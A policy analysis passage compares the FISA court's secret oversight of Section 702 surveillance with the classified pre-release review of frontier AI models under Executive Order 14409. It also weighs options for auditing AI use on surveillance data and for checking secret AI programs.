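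The staff worried that the rules might now be deterring proper searches as well. Justice Department officials told them that agents might be avoiding queries because of the paperwork, the constant audits and the fear of punishment for a simple mistake. If so, the FBI could miss a link between a foreign plotter and someone in the United States. But queries about politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

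PCLOB was weaker by the time it issued the report. President Trump had removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, and only one of its five seats was filled when the report came out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). No quorum voted on the findings. The findings do agree with those of the Justice Department's inspector general, who reported in October 2025 that the widespread improper searches appeared to have stopped. But the inspector general had looked at only one year and could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

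### The filter ruling

The compliance rate covers only the searches that the FBI identified as US-person queries. Suppose an agent looks up the foreign officer's messages and then picks the engineer in Ohio from a menu to see only the messages between the two. The agent has singled out an American's messages, but the original search named only a foreigner, and the FBI did not treat the second step as a separate query.

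In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that an FBI filter of this kind had been running searches that nobody counted. The FBI switched it off and later brought back a rebuilt version. The Volokh Conspiracy says the bureau now records and restricts use of the filter as it does other queries. PCLOB's staff thought the earlier risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter mostly showed agents messages that their first search had already found. That is a fair point about how much agents could see, but it doesn't address the purpose of the query rules, which is to make an agent give a reason before picking out an American.

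On March 17, 2026, the court approved the Section 702 certification for another year but objected to filtering tools that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *WIRED* and *The New York Times*, gives the fullest public account of the secret opinion. The court reportedly held that using the tools amounts to searching for Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild them. Senator Alex Padilla has said the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

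Eight days after the ruling, the government published *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. The agencies' fact sheets that month did not mention the court's findings, according to VPNLab.io. PCLOB's report followed on April 2, but its staff had examined only the rules the court approved in 2025. The high compliance rate and the court's objection can both be correct, because agents may follow the rules for the searches they record while a filter performs other searches that they do not record.

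The ruling suggests that the court had become better at examining technical tools since it approved the call-records program. The 2024 law called for an amicus in this review, but without the opinion the public cannot tell whether an amicus, the court's staff or the government alerted the judge to the filters.

### The missed deadline

Congress, meanwhile, postponed the expiry of Section 702 from April to June but then let the law lapse on June 12, leaving the March certification as the basis for surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies keep their protection from lawsuits and must still obey the government's existing directives, and the FISA court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Six days before the lapse, Republican committee chairmen Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley had urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorizing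 surveillance to fill the gap.

The deadline for reviewing the March opinion was September 13. The year before, ODNI had released the corresponding opinion after 178 days, just in time. In July 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify the March opinion by the deadline, but the deadline passed without a release. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6.

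The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had said before taking office that the government was "working arduously" to declassify the opinion. Some of it may need to stay secret, since it describes how analysts search intercepted messages. But the law lets the government black out such passages, and the government had published earlier opinions about the FBI's searches. The 2024 law sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

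On November 24, EPIC sued ODNI under the Freedom of Information Act in federal court in Washington, after the office failed to respond to EPIC's October request for the opinion. By then the release was 72 days overdue, according to the trade news site PPC Land. A judge could order the government to act, but such suits often take months, and the government can ask to keep classified passages secret.

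Members of Congress know more than the public. Senator Dick Durbin, who has read the opinion, told colleagues in June that it would change how they saw FISA and Americans' rights. But members who have read it cannot explain it to voters, much as Wyden and Udall could not explain the secret interpretation of Section 215 in 2012.

In November Clayton, Blanche and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702, warning that delay would endanger lives. According to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil-society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate, and asked for a rule requiring agents to get a court order before searching for Americans' messages. As of November 18 negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702,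 and in early December the opinion was still secret. If Congress does not act before the certification expires in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

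## Where does classified oversight of AI resemble the court, and should it be copied?

The government's secret review of new AI models resembles the FISA court mainly in how little outsiders can see. But an intelligence official decides instead of a judge, and the company that built the model takes part. The government's use of AI on surveillance data is a closer parallel, because the FISA court already supervises that data. A similar court might help settle disputes between AI developers and the government, but it would struggle to find out how a classified AI system behaves.

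### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early government access. The benchmark is a set procedure for measuring what a model can do in cyber operations.

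A company developing a new model can ask the government whether it qualifies as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials, then decides by comparing the model's abilities with a threshold that the agencies set. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe them as a period before public release.

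The order does not authorize compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have done so because it cites no statute that would support such a system.

Developers still had reason to wonder what would happen if they refused. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them for nineteen days. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group. It released the model broadly on July 9, after officials agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in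 June.

Both episodes came before the framework was finished, and export controls are a separate legal power. The episodes are good evidence that the government could put pressure on developers, but weaker evidence about how the review has worked since August. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights views the order more favorably in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

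### Why the framework is secret

On August 4, White House staff reviewed the completed framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies in the process. The order requires a classified benchmark but leaves open whether the framework should be public. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling".

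Pressure to publish grew in September. A coalition from the left and right asked for the text. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

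On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's index of them. One is the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another 28 are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17 that identify the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The index therefore confirms that the government has been clearing partners for early access, but does not name the partners or the models. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's arguments by early November.

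The government gave several reasons for secrecy. It told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also cited a cybersecurity information-sharing law and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. A Semafor columnist suggested another reason, that early access gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

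These reasons are convincing for some of the material. If the test questions became public, a developer could train a model to get a particular result, and a list of partners could be useful to hackers. The reasons are less convincing for rules about how a company enters the review, how long the review lasts and who makes the decision. FISA sets out rules of this kind in a public statute, even though the evidence in each case is secret.

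### The court and the model review compared

| | FISA court | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | A statute from 1978, amended several times | A presidential order that names no specific statute as its authority |
| **Decision-maker** | A federal judge | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| **Standard** | Probable cause for individual targets; FISA and the Fourth Amendment for Section 702 rules | A secret threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities |
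| **Opposing voice** | Usually none; an amicus in some cases | The developer takes part; the order gives no role to an independent opponent |
| **Appeal** | The government can appeal, and so can a company that challenges a directive; an amicus cannot | The order provides none |
| **Publication** | Yearly statistics, and edited versions of important opinions, sometimes late | The order is public; the framework is secret, and the order requires no public reports |
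| **Expiry** | Up to 90 days for an order against an American; normally one year for a certification | Up to 30 days of access for each model; no end date for the program |

The most striking difference is the NSA's role. The NSA is one of the agencies that must justify their work to a judge on the FISA court, but under the order its director helps set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it. The NSA also carries out cyber operations, so it may have its own uses for the models it reviews.

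The developer's participation removes one weakness of the court, because a developer, unlike a surveillance target, knows about the review and can dispute a bad test. But the developer wants to release the model, and it may prefer rules that keep out competitors. A deal that suits both the developer and the NSA could still harm a smaller developer, a hospital that relies on the model, or the public.

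The two bodies also answer different kinds of questions. A FISA judge asks whether the facts in an application meet a legal test. The reviewers of an AI model have to predict what it could do in the hands of many users, perhaps after further training or with better tools. Legal skill is of limited help in predicting this. But the reviewers can test the model themselves, while a FISA judge mostly has to rely on the government's description of a suspect or a surveillance system.

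### De Mooy's five tests

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. De Mooy argues that a legitimate process should let a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress answer five questions.

1. **What makes a model covered?** The exact tests can stay secret, but developers should know the types of ability that count and the standard of proof.
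2. **How long can a review last?** There should be a fixed maximum, after which the company may release the model unless the government cites a legal power to stop it.
3. **Who gets early access, and why?** Roughly 100 organizations had access in August, under no published criteria.
4. **How can a developer challenge a decision?** It should get written reasons, with secret details removed, and an appeal to another government authority.
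5. **What will the public learn, and when?** At a minimum, it should get yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction.

The public text of the order sets a 30-day limit, which only partly answers the second question, and leaves the others largely open. The FISA court does better on the first two because the statute sets its legal standards and the length of its orders. Its record on appeals and publication is mixed, since few targets can challenge an order and the March 2026 opinion is overdue.

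De Mooy also foresees that officials may fail to report. De Mooy proposes that they then have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures send the program back to lawmakers for renewal.

Export controls are a precedent for separating public rules from secret methods. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The equivalent for AI might be a public limit on the computing power used in training. De Mooy warns that such a limit can only be a first screen, because cheap additional training can change what a model can do. A developer could also combine several models and tools into a system with abilities that no test of a single model would detect.

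The government may have moved in the opposite direction on public reporting. In June it reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main AI testing unit, to stop publishing its model assessments. According to Gizmodo, the instruction came amid fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears could justify withholding dangerous details, but the center could publish a count of completed reviews without revealing any of them.

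### AI on surveillance data

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also requires the systems to operate within the law. The memorandum does not show that any agency has connected a language model to Section 702 data, but it makes the question more urgent.

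The rules for US-person queries are designed for searches in which an agent enters a term and gets back matching messages. FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve information. Suppose an agent instead asks a language model what the foreign officer's contacts in Ohio have been discussing. The request names no American, but to answer it, the model might find the engineer's name in one message, search for that name in others, and summarize the engineer's conversations.

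It is unclear which of these steps should count as the query. If the FBI records only the agent's request, an auditor may not realize that anyone searched for an American. If every search by the model counts, the software might have to stop halfway and wait for a supervisor's approval. The model may also have already read all the messages, so that it can describe the engineer without searching again.

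The court's reported March ruling on filters suggests that judges would look at what a tool does as well as what the agent types. Filters follow fixed rules that engineers can inspect, but a language model may respond differently to two similar requests. A record of the model's searches and sources would therefore be more useful to an auditor than the request alone.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4402* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in April. The bill would require a report on AI and access to "unminimized" FISA information, meaning data from which agencies have not yet removed protected details about Americans. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The report could show which systems can reach the data, but requiring it would not by itself settle when a prompt counts as a query.

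The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the wider problem a "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. Even experts often cannot explain why an AI system produced a certain result, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from examining the system. Nobody at the NSA fully understood even the call-records system, which was a conventional database. It may be impossible for anyone to fully understand a large AI model.

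A review of Deeks's book in the national security publication *Lawfare* suggests that the FISA court's declassified opinions show how the government could disclose more about its AI. The best of them support this. Judge Walton's 2009 order on the call records explained the rules, the violations and the remedy without revealing whom the NSA was watching. But somebody has to investigate a system and write down the findings before there is anything to declassify. A judge does this when deciding a case, whereas an agency that adopts an AI tool may never have to explain it to an outsider.

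### The drone-court precedent

Lawmakers have considered copying the FISA court before. In 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen whom officials described as a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. Two years later Senators Dianne Feinstein and Angus King raised the idea of a similar court to review such strikes. King objected to letting the executive branch act as prosecutor, judge, jury and executioner.

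James Robertson, the former FISA court judge, opposed a drone court because approving a strike in advance would not settle a dispute between opposing parties. He made much the same criticism of the FISA court. Jeh Johnson, who had just left as the Pentagon's top lawyer, acknowledged that judges would add some independence and rigor. But he expected a drone court to grant nearly every request, as the FISA court did, and then to face the same "rubber stamp" criticism. He also doubted that judges would want to approve killings.

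Others suggested different ways to check the strikes. Stephen Vladeck preferred to let victims' families sue for damages afterward, so that a court would hear from both sides. Neal Katyal, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, proposed a panel of security officials inside the executive branch, with government lawyers arguing for and against each strike. Congress never created a drone court.

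Robertson's objection is weaker against a court for AI model reviews. A developer that wants to release a model and an agency that wants to stop it are opposing parties, and both can present evidence. The court would also usually have more time to decide than it would before a drone strike. The objection is stronger against a court that approves the government's own secret AI systems, because nobody outside the government would be there to argue against them.

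An ordinary court may be enough for developers when the government takes formal action that they know about and can challenge. In August 2026, for example, a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a separate dispute from the one over export controls. The judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). An informal request to delay a release is much harder to challenge in court, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to sue.

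The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review whenever the government restricts a model, along with mandatory disclosure and perhaps a congressional override. It does not specify a secret court, and De Mooy's proposal for an appeal to "another government authority" would not require one.

### Other ways to check secret AI

Adding independent assessors to the testing would address the NSA's double role more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that when the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, nobody outside the process can catch errors. It proposes using research centers that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as the assessors. Government officials would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology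 would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

These centers have the technical staff that a court lacks. They do not depend on AI companies for money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government. Their value as overseers would depend heavily on whether they could report disagreements to Congress.

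In September, Trump and leading AI companies also agreed on a separate set of voluntary safety commitments, and Trump said he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On December 3, six companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee review by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Their job is to monitor the safety of the companies' models, so they would not check the NSA's decisions.

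Deeks looks to the law on covert action for a way to oversee the government's own high-risk AI. Under that law, the president must approve each secret operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees of Congress, normally before it begins. A similar rule for AI would make a named official responsible and prevent an agency from quietly adopting a dangerous system. It might also answer Silberman's objection to involving judges. But the committees would still depend on the agencies for information, and members could not easily warn the public about what they learned.

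A stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could examine AI systems after agencies start using them. Its staff can already study classified programs and publish findings, as they did with the FBI's searches. Continuing review suits AI better than a single approval because a software update can change how a system behaves. The board would need more technical experts, a mandate beyond counterterrorism, and protection against removals of members like those in 2025.

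Congress could instead require its own approval before agencies use AI for certain purposes, such as choosing surveillance targets without a human decision. Lawmakers could debate such a rule in public without revealing how any particular system works. They could not realistically vote on every new model or update, so the law would have to define broad categories of use and leave someone else to check that agencies followed it. Congress might also be slow to agree on such a law, as it has been on Section 702.
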